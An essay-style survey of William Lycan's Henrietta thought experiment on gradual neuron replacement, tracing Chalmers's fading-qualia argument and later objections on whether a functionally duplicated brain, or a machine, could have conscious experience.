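# Lycan's Henrietta: Gradual Neuron Replacement and the Persistence of Mind

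## What happens to Henrietta, and what does Lycan infer from it?

Henrietta is the subject of a thought experiment in the appendix to *Consciousness* (1987), a book by the American philosopher William Lycan. A virus is destroying her nervous system, and surgeons replace it a few neurons at a time with tiny devices that do the same work, until no living nerve tissue remains. Throughout, she talks, behaves and describes her sensations as she did before. Lycan uses the case to ask whether a machine could feel anything. He claims that people who deny that the rebuilt Henrietta feels must give a reason, and that the reason is harder to find than most of them suppose, but he does not claim to have proved that she feels.

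The feeling at issue is what philosophers call qualitative experience, or qualia, which is what it feels like to have a sensation, such as seeing red or being in pain. This differs from intelligence. Someone can accept that a chess program calculates, and even that it has something like beliefs about the board, and still think that nothing ever looks red to it. Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. On this view, pain is roughly the state that bodily damage causes and that causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. This description does not mention neurons, so functionalists think a machine whose internal states played the right roles could be in pain. Critics answer that something could fill all the roles and feel nothing. Ned Block's example is the population of China, organised to copy the causal pattern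 of a brain. Block found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, makes the idea of such a causal pattern precise. He defines a system's functional organisation using only the number of its components, the states each component can take, the rules by which each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on external inputs, and the rules for outputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation at a fine grain and are in corresponding states. Lycan describes Henrietta more loosely. He says that the devices duplicate the functions of her neurons well enough to leave her performance unimpaired, but doesn't say how much of a neuron's activity counts as its function.

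### The operations

Lycan (2009), in *Qualitative Experience in Machines*, imagines Henrietta, a normal human being with a virus that will eventually destroy her whole central nervous system. Surgeons replace a few of her neurons with electronic devices, and she performs exactly as before. They replace a few more, with the same success, and continue until machinery alone controls her behaviour. Readers may also suppose that the surgeons replace much of the rest of her body, an option that turns out to matter. Her intelligence, personality and gift for poetry survive. So do the sharpness of her senses, her judgements about what she perceives and her reports of what her experience is like, and Lycan gives these three the most weight.

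Lycan then introduces the "chauvinist", his label for someone who holds that no machine could have qualitative experience, however much it functions like us. A chauvinist has to maintain that Henrietta stopped feeling at some point in the series and is now no more sentient than a pocket calculator. Lycan imagines an especially boorish one saying so to her face. She protests that her inner life is as rich and vivid as ever. This comic scene turns a general denial about machines into a claim about one person's history, which raises the question of when she supposedly stopped feeling.

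Henrietta would protest in the same words whether or not she still felt anything, because the devices reproduce whatever her neurons contributed to her speech. Her testimony therefore carries only as much weight as behaviour in general, and Lycan had already argued, using another character, that behaviour does carry weight.

### Harry and the burden of proof

Harry is an android who looks entirely human and whose range of behaviour matches that of a talented American adult of the late twentieth century. His internal functional organisation is very like ours, though it runs on different hardware. Lycan assumes that the engineering difficulties have been solved, including the frame problem (roughly, how a reasoner works out which facts an action leaves unchanged). He thinks this is fair because his opponents say that no amount of extra information processing would make a machine feel, so on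 their view a perfect Harry would be no closer to feeling than a crude one.

We judge that other people have experiences from what they do and say in their circumstances. Philosophers disagree about why this evidence justifies the judgement, but hardly anyone except a general sceptic about other minds doubts that it does. Harry supplies the same sort of evidence. The justification is defeasible, meaning that a further fact, called a defeater, can cancel the evidence's support. For example, a man sobbing on a railway platform seems to be grieving, but if we learn that he is rehearsing a play, his sobs are no longer evidence of grief. Lycan argues that anyone who denies that Harry has experiences must likewise produce a defeater.

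Lycan offers two cases against an objection he knew from the philosophers Christopher Hill and Andrew Melnyk, that behaviour persuades us only because we take other people to be built as we are. In the first, a child who knows no biology is about as well justified as an adult in thinking that someone is in pain. In the second, we watch a videotape of humanlike creatures, possibly from another planet and with an unfamiliar biology, and credit them with minds without stopping to think. The second case is stronger, because a child who has never heard of neurons can still see that her mother is the same kind of creature as herself, so her judgement may rely on likeness. In his 2009 replies to critics, Lycan conceded that likeness of material would add to the evidence. That concession weakens the claim that Harry's evidence is fully equal to ours, but it doesn't remove the presumption in Harry's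 favour, since evidence can be good without being the best available.

Against Harry alone, an opponent can say that he never felt anything and leave it there. Nobody can say that about Henrietta, who started with ordinary sensations. With both characters in place the argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour in its circumstances justifies us in ascribing qualitative experience to other people, unless a defeater cancels the justification.
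2. This evidence does not depend on assumptions about what is inside them.
3. Harry behaves in every circumstance as a human being might.
4. So there is strong evidence that Harry has qualitative experience, and anyone who denies it needs a defeater.
5. Henrietta had qualitative experience before her first operation, and her behaviour, sensory judgements and reports stay the same through all the operations.
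6. Anyone who says that she has none at the end must hold that it ceased somewhere along the way.
7. Nothing in her behaviour marks such a place, so the denier needs a defeater that comes into force during the series.
8. Until someone supplies one, the presumption is that she still feels.

Lycan rejects the slippery-slope inference that steps 5 to 7 may seem to make, that because no single operation makes a difference, all of them together make none. The same reasoning would prove that nobody goes bald by losing hairs one at a time. He says that a defeater may cut in at some point, and that the point may be vague. He could hardly have said otherwise, because he argues in *Consciousness and Experience* (1996) that conscious awareness is itself vague and comes in degrees. He also denies that he begs the question. He leaves it open that more things could defeat the evidence in a machine's case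 than in a human's, and asks only that the opponent name one.

So a critic hasn't lost the argument just because they can't say which operation ended Henrietta's ability to feel. People recognise bald men without knowing which hair made the difference. The boundary can be vague as long as the critic can find some difference between the first Henrietta and the last that plausibly bears on feeling. Finding that difference is the critic's main task, although the challenge to draw a line is the most memorable part of the case.

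### Being an artifact, and not being alive

Lycan says he can think of three defeaters specific to machines, and the abridged 2009 online text discusses two. The first is origin, since people built Harry on a workbench for their own purposes. To test whether this matters, Lycan imagines Hubert, a biological humanoid that scientists assemble from billions of synthesised human cells as a molecular duplicate of an existing person. Lycan thinks there is little doubt that Hubert would have qualitative experience, and that if he lacked it, his early history would probably not be the reason. Lycan calls discrimination against Harry because of his birthplace almost literally a case of racism.

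Hubert was manufactured but has living tissue, while Henrietta was born human and ends up with no nerve tissue. A critic who objects only to manufacture would have to reject Hubert and could not object to Henrietta, even after her last neuron is replaced. Most critics want the opposite, so their real objection must be to what Henrietta has become.

The second candidate, which Lycan takes from Paul Ziff's article *The Feelings of Robots* (1959), is that Harry is not a living organism and only living things can feel. Lycan asks what being alive means. If it means moving by oneself, growing and regulating one's own functions, or reproducing, a machine could be alive. If it means metabolising or consisting of protein, a machine very likely could not, but then someone has to explain why a thing must metabolise to feel pain, and Lycan finds it hard to imagine that argument.

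If losing her metabolism means that Henrietta is no longer alive, then she has died. Yet her friends would have to convince her of this, and she might object to being buried or cremated. They could even ask her which hymns she wanted at her funeral. The example suggests that losing one's metabolism in this way would have few of the consequences that make death matter to us. It doesn't settle whether loss of feeling would be one of them, which is the question in dispute.

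Douglas Long, a colleague of Lycan's at the University of North Carolina, has defended Ziff's side without relying on protein. In *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, Long (2010) argues that behaviour expresses feeling because it arises from a living creature's own needs and interests, such as getting food, water and mates and avoiding injury. On his view, a robot's goals belong to the engineers who gave it them. Long thinks a robot's display of feeling is always like that of an actor who shows anguish he does not feel. He therefore denies that a perfect imitation of behaviour is the same behaviour, and so rejects step 3 as Lycan understands it.

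Lycan's answers come from the full chapter behind the online text, which Long cites. Lycan argues that a purpose is no less real for having come from a designer rather than from nature. He adds that what Harry encounters will modify his program, and that chance defects, bugs and built-in randomisers will give him quirks, until people who knew only the original program can hardly predict him. Long replies that a machine can depart from its original program without acquiring concerns of its own. Long is right, and the quirks are the weakest part of Lycan's answer. The point about purposes is stronger, because Long accepts that a Hubert grown to order would have a mind. A designer's involvement in making a creature is therefore not enough to show that it lacks a mind. Long's objection then depends on the difference between living and nonliving systems, and Lycan had asked his opponents to explain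 why that difference is relevant.

Long accepts Lycan's challenge to say where Henrietta stops feeling. He first put that point at the stage where the surgeons have replaced so much of her cortex that she counts as brain dead, but by 2010 he had second thoughts. If they replace only her nervous system, she is a cyborg, an electronic control centre in an otherwise living body, and she may still count as an organism whose needs carry over from her earlier life. He says that she might well be "cold and dead inside", a machine voicing out-of-date information about a woman's motives, only if they replace her other organs too. So Long no longer has to deny that she feels in the basic version of the story, where the surgeons stop at the nervous system. His objection applies only to the version in which they also replace her other organs, which Lycan mentioned in passing as an optional addition.

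### The order of the replacement arguments

Lycan was thinking about robots long before he introduced Henrietta. The bibliography of his *Abortion and the Civil Rights of Machines* (1985) lists a 1972 public lecture, "The Civil Rights of Robots". According to his *Vita* (2020), he gave the abortion paper as a lecture at the University of Michigan in 1975, and a version appeared in Sydney in 1983 before the expanded one of 1985. Harry appears in the 1985 paper. The earliest date Lycan gives for Henrietta's argument is 1987, as his notes to the online text trace the arguments from both characters to pages 125 and 126 of *Consciousness*. A textbook reprinted the book's appendix, "Machine Consciousness", in 1995. Lycan retold both arguments in a chapter of *The Digital Phoenix* (1998), a collection on computers and philosophy, and the National Humanities Center put the abridgement online in 2009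 with comments and his replies.

Readers have sometimes credited Lycan with showing more than he claims. Lokhorst (1999), reviewing *The Digital Phoenix*, praised his chapter for showing that there is no reason at all to hold that machines cannot have qualitative experience. Lycan says only that he knows of no good reason to hold this, and that the other side has to find one.

Lycan was also not the first to imagine gradual replacement. Long points to L. Frank Baum's Oz books, where Dorothy explains that the Tin Woodman is alive because he began as a man of flesh and acquired his tin parts one by one. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a surgical transfer from brain to computer in a 1978 essay, nine years before Lycan's book. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the idea against John Searle, who had argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. Pylyshyn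 imagined chips replacing brain cells one after another, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He suggested that, on Searle's view, the patient would keep talking exactly as before but would at some stage stop meaning anything by it. The procedure is the same as Lycan's, but Pylyshyn's example concerns meaning rather than feeling. Lycan also contributed a commentary to the debate over Searle's article.

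Tom Cuda followed in 1985 with *Against Neural Chauvinism*. His patient is Fred, whose neurons are gradually replaced by homunculi, tiny people who each do the job of one cell. The result is the sort of system that critics of functionalism had thought most obviously mindless, a crowd of little agents passing signals to one another. Lycan introduced Henrietta two years later, with electronic devices replacing her neurons instead.

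In 1995 Chalmers called the scenario "relatively familiar". His note on earlier versions names Pylyshyn, Steven Savitt, Cuda and Searle, among others, but not Lycan or Moravec. Lycan compares the patient before and after the operations and asks who has to justify the claim that something has been lost. Chalmers instead asks what she would experience halfway through.

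## Could her experience fade without her noticing?

Lycan challenges his opponent to say which operation ended Henrietta's feeling, but he allows that there may be no exact point. A critic can therefore answer that her experience faded over many operations. Chalmers argues that this answer is hard to defend. If her experience faded while her reports stayed the same, then for much of the series Henrietta was awake, rational and badly mistaken about what she was feeling.

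Chalmers argues by reductio, assuming the view he opposes and deriving something too implausible to accept. He supposes that Robot, a silicon functional isomorph of himself, feels nothing, and he imagines a series of systems leading from himself to Robot. In the first, one chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and convert its output back into signals the surrounding neurons can use. When another chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can communicate directly, so transducers remain only where silicon meets living tissue. By the end, no living tissue is left. All the systems share one functional organisation, so they all say and do the same things. If Chalmers has rich experience and Robot has none, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.

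Chalmers thinks sudden loss is very unlikely. If one neuron could make the difference, surgeons could switch back and forth between it and its chip, turning a whole field of experience on and off. They could also replace the neuron in smaller and smaller steps, until replacing a few molecules ended all experience. Any particular point for the loss, such as 25 or 50 per cent silicon, would be arbitrary. The laws connecting brains with experience would also contain a jump, whereas in every fundamental law we know of, one quantity depends continuously on another.

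### Joe at the basketball game

Chalmers imagines having a throbbing headache at a basketball game, where the crowd is shouting and the uniforms are bright red and yellow. Joe, a system about halfway between Chalmers and Robot, is in the same situation. If experience fades along the series, Joe may see faint pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hear a distant rumble and feel only a slight twinge. Shades of red that differ in Chalmers's experience may be the same in Joe's, although Joe's visual system still tells the wavelengths apart. Yet Joe exclaims about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, and he isn't lying, because he makes the same judgements as Chalmers.

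Suppose we could score the vividness of experience after each neuron is replaced, from 1 for Chalmers down to 0 for Robot. If any one replacement lowers the score by more than 0.1, the loss is sudden, and a single neuron accounts for over a tenth of the vividness of someone's whole experience. If none does, the experience fades, and at some stage the score first reaches 0.5 or less. It was above 0.5 one replacement earlier and fell by at most 0.1, so the subject at this stage scores between 0.4 and 0.5. But the reports never change, so he sincerely reports a vividness of 1.

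Smaller steps don't remove the problem. If vividness fell by the same amount with each of 100 billion neuron replacements, each one would reduce it by only a hundred-billionth of its original level. But vividness would still be between 40% and 60% of that level at about 20 billion stages, and the subject would report full vividness at every one of them.

Chalmers finds this error implausible because Joe is conscious, rational and paying attention. Our experience does fade as we fall asleep, but our functioning changes too, and a drowsy person doesn't usually believe that he is wide awake. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that something has gone wrong with the way they form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as ever. Robot's mistake, if it is one, would be less strange, because no conscious subject would be making it. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience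 has probably not faded and that Robot is probably conscious. If Henrietta's devices preserve her functional organisation, the same reasoning would apply to her, and her protest that her inner life is intact would be true.

### Heaps and laws of nature

The argument from neuron replacement can resemble the sorites, or argument of the heap, which is the slippery-slope inference that Lycan rejected, and people sometimes present it that way. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), a defence of non-physicalist views of mind, sets out the functionalist's case as an induction. Replacing one neuron is a negligible change that leaves consciousness the same, so replacing every neuron, one at a time, must leave it the same too. That version fails just as the argument about baldness does.

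Chalmers allows that each replacement might dim experience slightly. He objects to the result, which is a rational person who is wrong about nearly everything they are experiencing. His argument therefore depends on how closely experience and judgement go together, not on the sorites paradox.

He also admits that the idea of Joe involves no contradiction, and argues only that the actual laws of nature are unlikely to allow such a person. He calls this a plausibility argument and says that opponents can keep their view if they accept its implausible consequences. If the argument works for silicon, it also works for a crowd of homunculi, and Chalmers accepts that a suitably organised population would be conscious. Someone who finds that harder to believe than Joe's mistake can conclude instead that the population would not be conscious and that someone like Joe could exist.

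Fading qualia concerns whether an isomorph feels anything, and Chalmers adds a second argument, "dancing qualia", to show that it must also feel the same things as the original. Suppose he sees red where his isomorph sees blue, and that ten steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain, lead from him to the isomorph. Red and blue are too different to be linked by ten unnoticeable changes, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. Surgeons build a silicon copy of the part of the brain replaced in that step, install it beside the original and connect both to a switch. Each time someone flips the switch, the apple on Chalmers's desk changes colour in his experience. He is looking straight at it but notices nothing, because his functional organisation is the same in both positions. In 1995 Chalmers thought this was even harder to believe than Joe's mistake, but he has since come to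 regard fading qualia as the stronger argument.

### A patient who knows that she is going blind

Searle had already described a patient who doesn't share Joe's mistake. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagines that chips gradually replace someone's brain and that her conscious experience shrinks while her behaviour stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to shout that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice say, outside her control, that she sees something red. If Henrietta were in this position, the protest would not come from her. She would listen in horror as her voice described a rich inner life, until she was no longer conscious.

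Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could hold her new beliefs. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported her earlier beliefs, such as those about basketball, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are having the horrified thoughts. So the change from "nice game" to "I'm going blind" would have to happen with no change in how the system works. Someone who thinks beliefs belong to a non-physical mind could accept this, but most people who think consciousness depends on biology could not, because they take thinking to be something the brain does.

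I find no easy way around this for Searle's patient.

On this reply, Henrietta's protest is her own after all, because she believes what she says. But that doesn't show her belief is true, since Joe also believes what he says.

### Asking the patient

Susan Schneider (2016) proposes using gradual replacement as a real test of whether a material can support consciousness. In her "chip test", while the patient is awake, surgeons use a chip to replace a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of experience. If the patient loses part of her visual field, Schneider says, she "will probably notice". One failure might only mean that the chip was badly designed. But if engineers tried for years and never produced a working chip, we should perhaps conclude that the material can't support consciousness. If the patient notices no loss, the material is suitable in principle, though a particular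 AI that uses it might still have the wrong organisation.

Schneider doesn't assume that the chips will be functional isomorphs of the tissue they replace, so a patient with an imperfect chip might well report a loss. That change in what the patient said would show that the chip had failed to do some of the old tissue's work. It would not show whether silicon would still be unsuitable for experience if it did all of that work. Henrietta's devices leave her reports the same by stipulation, so she would pass the chip test whether or not she still felt anything.

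Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, call this an "audience problem". People who want the test suspect a fully silicon brain could claim to be conscious when it wasn't. They should suspect the same of a partly silicon brain, whose reports would be the same either way. Schneider had considered a "sham qualia chip", designed to make patients believe falsely that they still had an experience, but thought building one would take deliberate, expensive work, so we would probably know about it. But Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection doesn't require deception. An honest engineer who copies the signals a brain region sends to its neighbours will also copy the signals that lead the patient to say she can see.

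Schwitzgebel (2010) had already made a similar point about dancing qualia in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. He imagines that we introspect using a module near the front of the brain, which receives input from the visual cortex at the back. If surgeons change the back of the brain so that experience differs but the input to the module doesn't, we should expect the module to miss the difference. He admits that real introspection is unlikely to be this simple, but the example gives a reason why Joe would be wrong, and Chalmers's argument relies on such an error being hard to explain. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) compares the error to one made by someone looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light green. Even with excellent eyesight, they would call the tree green.

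In the same post he extends the audience problem to fading qualia. Chalmers wants to persuade people who are unsure whether Robot is conscious, and who therefore can't take Robot's reports at face value. They also can't trust the reports of the system just before Robot, which has one living neuron left. Chalmers starts from ordinary people, whose reports we trust, and extends that trust along the series to Joe. A doubter can start from Robot and extend distrust in the other direction, and Joe is too far from both ends for either starting point to settle his case. Claiming that introspection is infallible doesn't help, because the doubter can then ask whether Joe is introspecting or only producing the same words.

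Chalmers points out that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious, so there is someone to be mistaken. But the module example explains how a conscious person could be mistaken. Chalmers also says that nothing in Joe is malfunctioning. Schwitzgebel instead sides with Ned Block, who argued in 2023 that Joe's condition is itself a pathology that makes introspection unreliable. Our evidence that rational people judge their experience well comes from people with ordinary brains, so it is weak evidence about someone whose brain is half silicon.

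This objection seriously weakens the argument as a way of persuading doubters. The argument still has simplicity in its favor, since it would be neater if everyone in the series were conscious and reported it correctly. Schwitzgebel grants this, and he accepts Chalmers's conclusion for other reasons. He thinks humans are unlikely to be among the few species with the right material for consciousness, out of all the sophisticated species that probably exist in the universe. But his objection means that Henrietta's reports halfway through the operations give a doubter no more reason to believe her than her protest at the end does.

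### Neither fading nor vanishing

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts for the sake of argument that conscious people generally judge their experience correctly, but still denies that Robot must be conscious. He first published his argument as a working paper in March 2024, and the journal *Synthese* accepted the final version, *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025), in October 2025.

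Mogensen starts from a biological theory in which an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, much as water is H2O. Something with the same structure in another material would not be that experience, just as another drinkable, transparent liquid would not be water. During the replacements, the overall pattern of activity stays the same and only the material changes. So the patient never switches to a different pattern of brain activity, such as one that would be an experience of faint pink, and at every stage she has either the original experience or none.

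But it is vague how much of the active material must be neural for the pattern to count as brain activity. Mogensen compares a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, bit by bit. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is still a bronze, but it has certainly not become a bronze of somebody else. In the same way, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, while he definitely has no fainter one. Mogensen's account therefore differs from fading as follows:

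| Stage | If experience fades | On Mogensen's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first replacement | Full vividness | She definitely has the full experience |
| Around the middle | About half vividness | It is indeterminate whether she has the full experience, and she definitely has no other |
| After the last replacement | No experience | She definitely has no experience |

The scores from 1 to 0 were based on the assumption that every subject has an experience of some definite vividness. Mogensen can keep the falling numbers but read them as degrees of truth. A score of 0.5 then means that "she has the full experience" is half true, rather than that she has half the experience. On this reading, no one in the series is both definitely conscious and wrong about what her experience is like. Joe may wrongly say that he is definitely conscious, but Mogensen points out that we have no agreed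 examples of borderline consciousness that we could use to learn how accurate people in that state are.

Chalmers doubts that consciousness can have borderline cases. Mogensen replies that it is hard to believe in a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life when evolution proceeded so gradually. He adds that ruling out borderline cases comes close to begging the question against anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity, because "brain activity" is obviously vague. Lycan thinks that awareness is vague too, so he could not easily side with Chalmers.

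Some philosophers hold that even vague words have exact boundaries, which we can't discover. If they are right, then on the biological theory one particular replacement ends the full experience. Mogensen thinks this is less absurd than Chalmers supposes. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page, but every sentence before that still describes the socks as brightly colored. Experience might likewise represent the uniforms as bright red until it ends, while whatever carries that content decays. If we learn about our experiences mainly by attending to what they represent, as many philosophers think, nobody would notice the decay.

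In 2024, Sebastián and Martínez defended sudden loss in another way. As Mogensen explains, they suppose that vividness, H, changes over time according to the equation dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵, where L depends on the number of active neurons. When L falls below −1/4, zero becomes the only value at which H can settle, so a tiny further loss of neurons makes vividness fall from about 0.7 to zero. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. He also notes that H still passes through every value on the way down, and the equation alone doesn't determine whether this happens quickly. The pencil example avoids both problems because it relies only on the difference between a message and what carries it.

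Mogensen's reply is weakest on the order of the operations. Suppose the surgeons replace all the neurons that handle vision before touching any others. It seems natural for a biological theorist to say that the patient is now blind but still hears and feels. In that case she is definitely conscious and wrong about her experience, so Chalmers's argument applies again. To avoid this, Mogensen needs holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Replacing the visual neurons would then only make it less clear whether the whole pattern still counted as brain activity, rather than removing sight while leaving hearing intact.

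Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it with some qualifications, so he can't easily object to it. Other philosophers reject it because they think local activity at the back of the brain can be conscious by itself. But the patient might be unable to report such activity, so their view gives us another reason to doubt that people always notice what they experience. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) says that he is confident about vagueness but wavers on holism, and that he has certainly not refuted Chalmers.

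On Mogensen's account, Henrietta's protest is neither definitely true nor definitely false for a stretch of operations, and it is false by the end. But he assumes the biological theory without arguing for it. A critic of Lycan who uses Mogensen's reply can explain how Henrietta might lose her experience without ever seeing faint pink, but still has to give a reason to think that the activity must take place in neurons.

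## Can a device do all that a neuron does, and would that be enough?

Someone who thinks that experience needs neurons might argue that neurons do things no device could do, so Henrietta's surgeons would fail. Or they might argue that the surgeons could succeed completely and she would still stop feeling, because experience depends on something besides function. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar finds both ideas in recent work. He reads Ned Block as holding that biology contributes something to consciousness that isn't functional, and the philosopher Rosa Cao as holding that the contribution is functional but only biology can make it. Lycan's story could not happen if Cao is right, but if Block is right it could, and Henrietta might feel nothing at the end of it.

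### The 2009 exchange

Lycan met both kinds of objection in late 2009, when philosophers and scientists commented on the online text of *Qualitative Experience in Machines*. William Robinson agreed with him that being manufactured, not being alive and not being made of protein don't rule out feeling. Robinson wrote that it matters whether the causes of experience are present, and researchers look for those causes among the activation states of groups of neurons. If Henrietta's devices enter the same states, she still feels, but if they produce her behaviour in some other way, she is a zombie, a being that acts as we do and feels nothing. Lycan doesn't specify which kind of device she has.

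In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block described a case in human colour vision that may be a real example of Robinson's distinction. Two of the retina's three kinds of cone are mainly responsible for telling red from green, and they normally contain different pigments. One inherited form of colour blindness puts the first pigment in both kinds, and another puts the second in both. Someone who inherits both conditions has the pigments swapped. On certain assumptions about how the cones connect to the rest of the visual system, red things look to this person the way green things look to others. Nobody can yet test those assumptions, but Block says that such people certainly exist, act much like anyone else and don't know they are unusual. If he is right about their experience, ordinary behaviour can hide a difference in the states that cause it. But the difference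 is functional, since it lies in which cones respond to which light, so the example supports Robinson without showing that material matters.

In *Comments on: Qualitative Experience in Machines*, Lycan (2009) replied that he had supposed parallel causes, and that objecting to them because they aren't organic just repeats the original dispute. That reply is fair for Harry, because Lycan had stipulated that Harry's flow of information was parallel to ours. Lycan described Henrietta's devices more loosely, so Robinson's question about her is a good one, and Lycan agreed with him "that my Henrietta example does not settle anything".

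Cara Spencer argued that a being's similarity to oneself is also evidence that it has experiences. An alien might persuade her that it had them, but it would need to show more behavioural evidence than a human would. In response to her and Robinson, Lycan conceded that material similarity would strengthen the case, though he still thought behaviour alone was enough evidence for aliens.

The concession matters more for Henrietta than for the visitors because, if likeness counts as evidence, the evidence that she feels gets weaker with each operation, even though her behaviour never changes. A critic could then gradually lose confidence without ever finding a defeater. Lycan can reply that the remaining evidence is strong enough, but he has to argue for that, because shifting the burden of proof doesn't establish how strong the evidence is.

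Frank Jackson agreed with Lycan, but only because he had become a materialist. A dualist thinks that laws of nature connect bodily facts with separate facts about experience. Those laws might require only functional organisation, in which case Lycan's argument works, or they might also require some feature of living nerve tissue. Jackson argued that because the people and animals we know about all have brains of the same general kind, a dualist has to leave open that experience requires a brain of that kind. Lycan accepted this and wondered why it wouldn't apply to materialists too. It does, because a materialist who identifies experience with brain activity, like the biological theorist in Mogensen's argument, has chosen a different physical property from the one functionalists choose. Lycan's reply therefore leaves materialism neutral about Henrietta, and the step from "she is physical"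 to "she feels" needs functionalism as a further premise.

Lycan reached what he called a stalemate with Douglas Long. Long, who ties feeling to a living creature's needs, thought Henrietta's reports of her feelings would go out of date once surgeons had replaced her other organs too. Lycan answered that as a functionalist he takes such states to be genuinely psychological, but he admitted that he had no compelling argument against Long. Henrietta's report is out of date if she says she is hungry but has no stomach. Long's description is less suited to her saying that her artificial hand hurts while a stove is melting it, because that report is current and fits her pulling the hand away. Long would have to say that the damage doesn't matter to her, which is the point in dispute.

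Despite his many concessions, Lycan still claimed to have shown that a feeling machine is conceptually possible. The engineer Pentti Haikonen had complained that Harry can't have experiences because, like Homer Simpson, he doesn't exist. Lycan replied that his opponents had started the argument by declaring that no machine could feel, however closely its information processing resembled a human being's. He took this to be a conceptual claim, like the claim that no bachelor is married, and a coherent imaginary case is enough to refute such a claim. There may still be contingent reasons why nobody could build a feeling creature from electronic parts, but scientists would have to discover them.

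This claim is sensible, but it needs more support than a coherent story about a machine's behaviour. An opponent can accept every detail about what Harry does and still deny that it makes sense to add that he feels. To answer this opponent, Lycan relies on his argument that Harry's behaviour is good evidence of feeling, and that argument is defeasible. Even if the refutation succeeds, it doesn't answer most of his 2009 critics. Robinson and Jackson asked what experience depends on in the actual world, and neither said that a feeling machine was a contradiction.

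### What a neuron does

The philosopher Ronald Endicott granted that a system with exactly our functional organisation would have experiences, but suggested that only something with the right neural construction could have that organisation. If so, Harry and Henrietta are imaginable but physically impossible, and we could not show otherwise with a thought experiment.

One commenter offered a specific reason. The comment is unsigned in the online text, but its author was evidently the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. The commenter mentions teaming up with the physicist Roger Penrose on a theory of consciousness based on microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, and the University of Arizona records that Hameroff did so. *The "conscious pilot"* (Hameroff, 2009), published the same year as the comment, sets out the idea behind it. Besides releasing chemicals at synapses, some neurons communicate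 through gap junctions, direct electrical connections that can bind many cells into a temporary unit that fires in synchrony. Hameroff thinks consciousness depends on such units, and on his view replacing Henrietta's neurons one by one would destroy what carries her consciousness.

The comment shows that a device handling only synaptic signals would be inadequate, but not that a device couldn't also connect electrically to its neighbours. Chalmers similarly allows that if glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, have a significant role, they belong to the functional organisation and the surgeons must replace them too. Hameroff observes that *Paramecium*, a single cell with no synapses, finds food, avoids predators and learns, and he credits this to its microtubules. He estimates that the microtubules in one neuron could carry out 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁶ for 100 billion neurons. This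 raises the standard for Henrietta's devices only if microtubules really do such work in the brain, and Hameroff's own university page calls the wider theory highly controversial.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, makes a case that doesn't depend on any one mechanism. Neurons do more than add up their inputs and either fire or not, which is how replacement thought experiments usually picture them. They also respond to nitric oxide, which spreads straight through cell membranes, so a device would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Cells called astrocytes help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also works as a signal. A neuron also changes as it operates, and this alters its later responses, so a device that matched only its current inputs and outputs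 would gradually stop behaving like the neuron.

On Cao's account, evolution has tangled the brain's signalling together with its metabolism, and each additional job a part must do rules out more materials. A brain's colour has nothing to do with how it works, yet probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does. Silicon might be unsuitable in the same way, even if being made of silicon were irrelevant in itself. Cao quotes Lycan's 1981 remark that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain". He meant that the mind probably belongs at a more abstract level than nerve cells. Cao draws a conclusion less welcome to him, that the more detail a functionalist includes in the description, the closer functionalism comes to requiring biology. She is more hopeful about copying narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties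 then matter.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses Cao's argument against neural replacement and adds his own example. Some neurons seem to fire to protect themselves from harmful by-products of metabolism. He concludes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that a perfect silicon substitute would need a metabolism too, and that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle". That doesn't follow, because the neighbouring cells receive the neuron's spikes and not its waste. A device could keep a running estimate of how much waste the neuron would have accumulated, and fire when the neuron would have fired. The better objection is that the device may be too slow. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computation, and a device can't replace the neuron if it responds too late.

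How much of this matters depends on how exact the copy has to be. Lycan requires only that Henrietta's performance be unimpaired. Chalmers requires organisation fine enough to determine a person's behavioural dispositions, and thinks the level of neurons is likely to be enough. Neither requires a copy of every molecular event, and Chalmers notes that molecular details in our own brains change constantly while the functions stay much the same. A critic therefore has to show that the unavoidable errors would add up to a change in what Henrietta does. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, cites Peter Godfrey-Smith for the view that they would, but presents this as a challenge to silicon minds, not a disproof.

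Seth also describes a way to investigate the question by measuring whether networks of neurons are causally closed. A level of description is causally closed if intervening at that level is enough to determine what happens there, so that knowing about smaller parts adds nothing. Engineers design computers to have this property, which is why programmers can ignore transistors. If networks of neurons had it too, surgeons could copy the network without copying the chemistry. Seth expects that brains may lack it partly or wholly.

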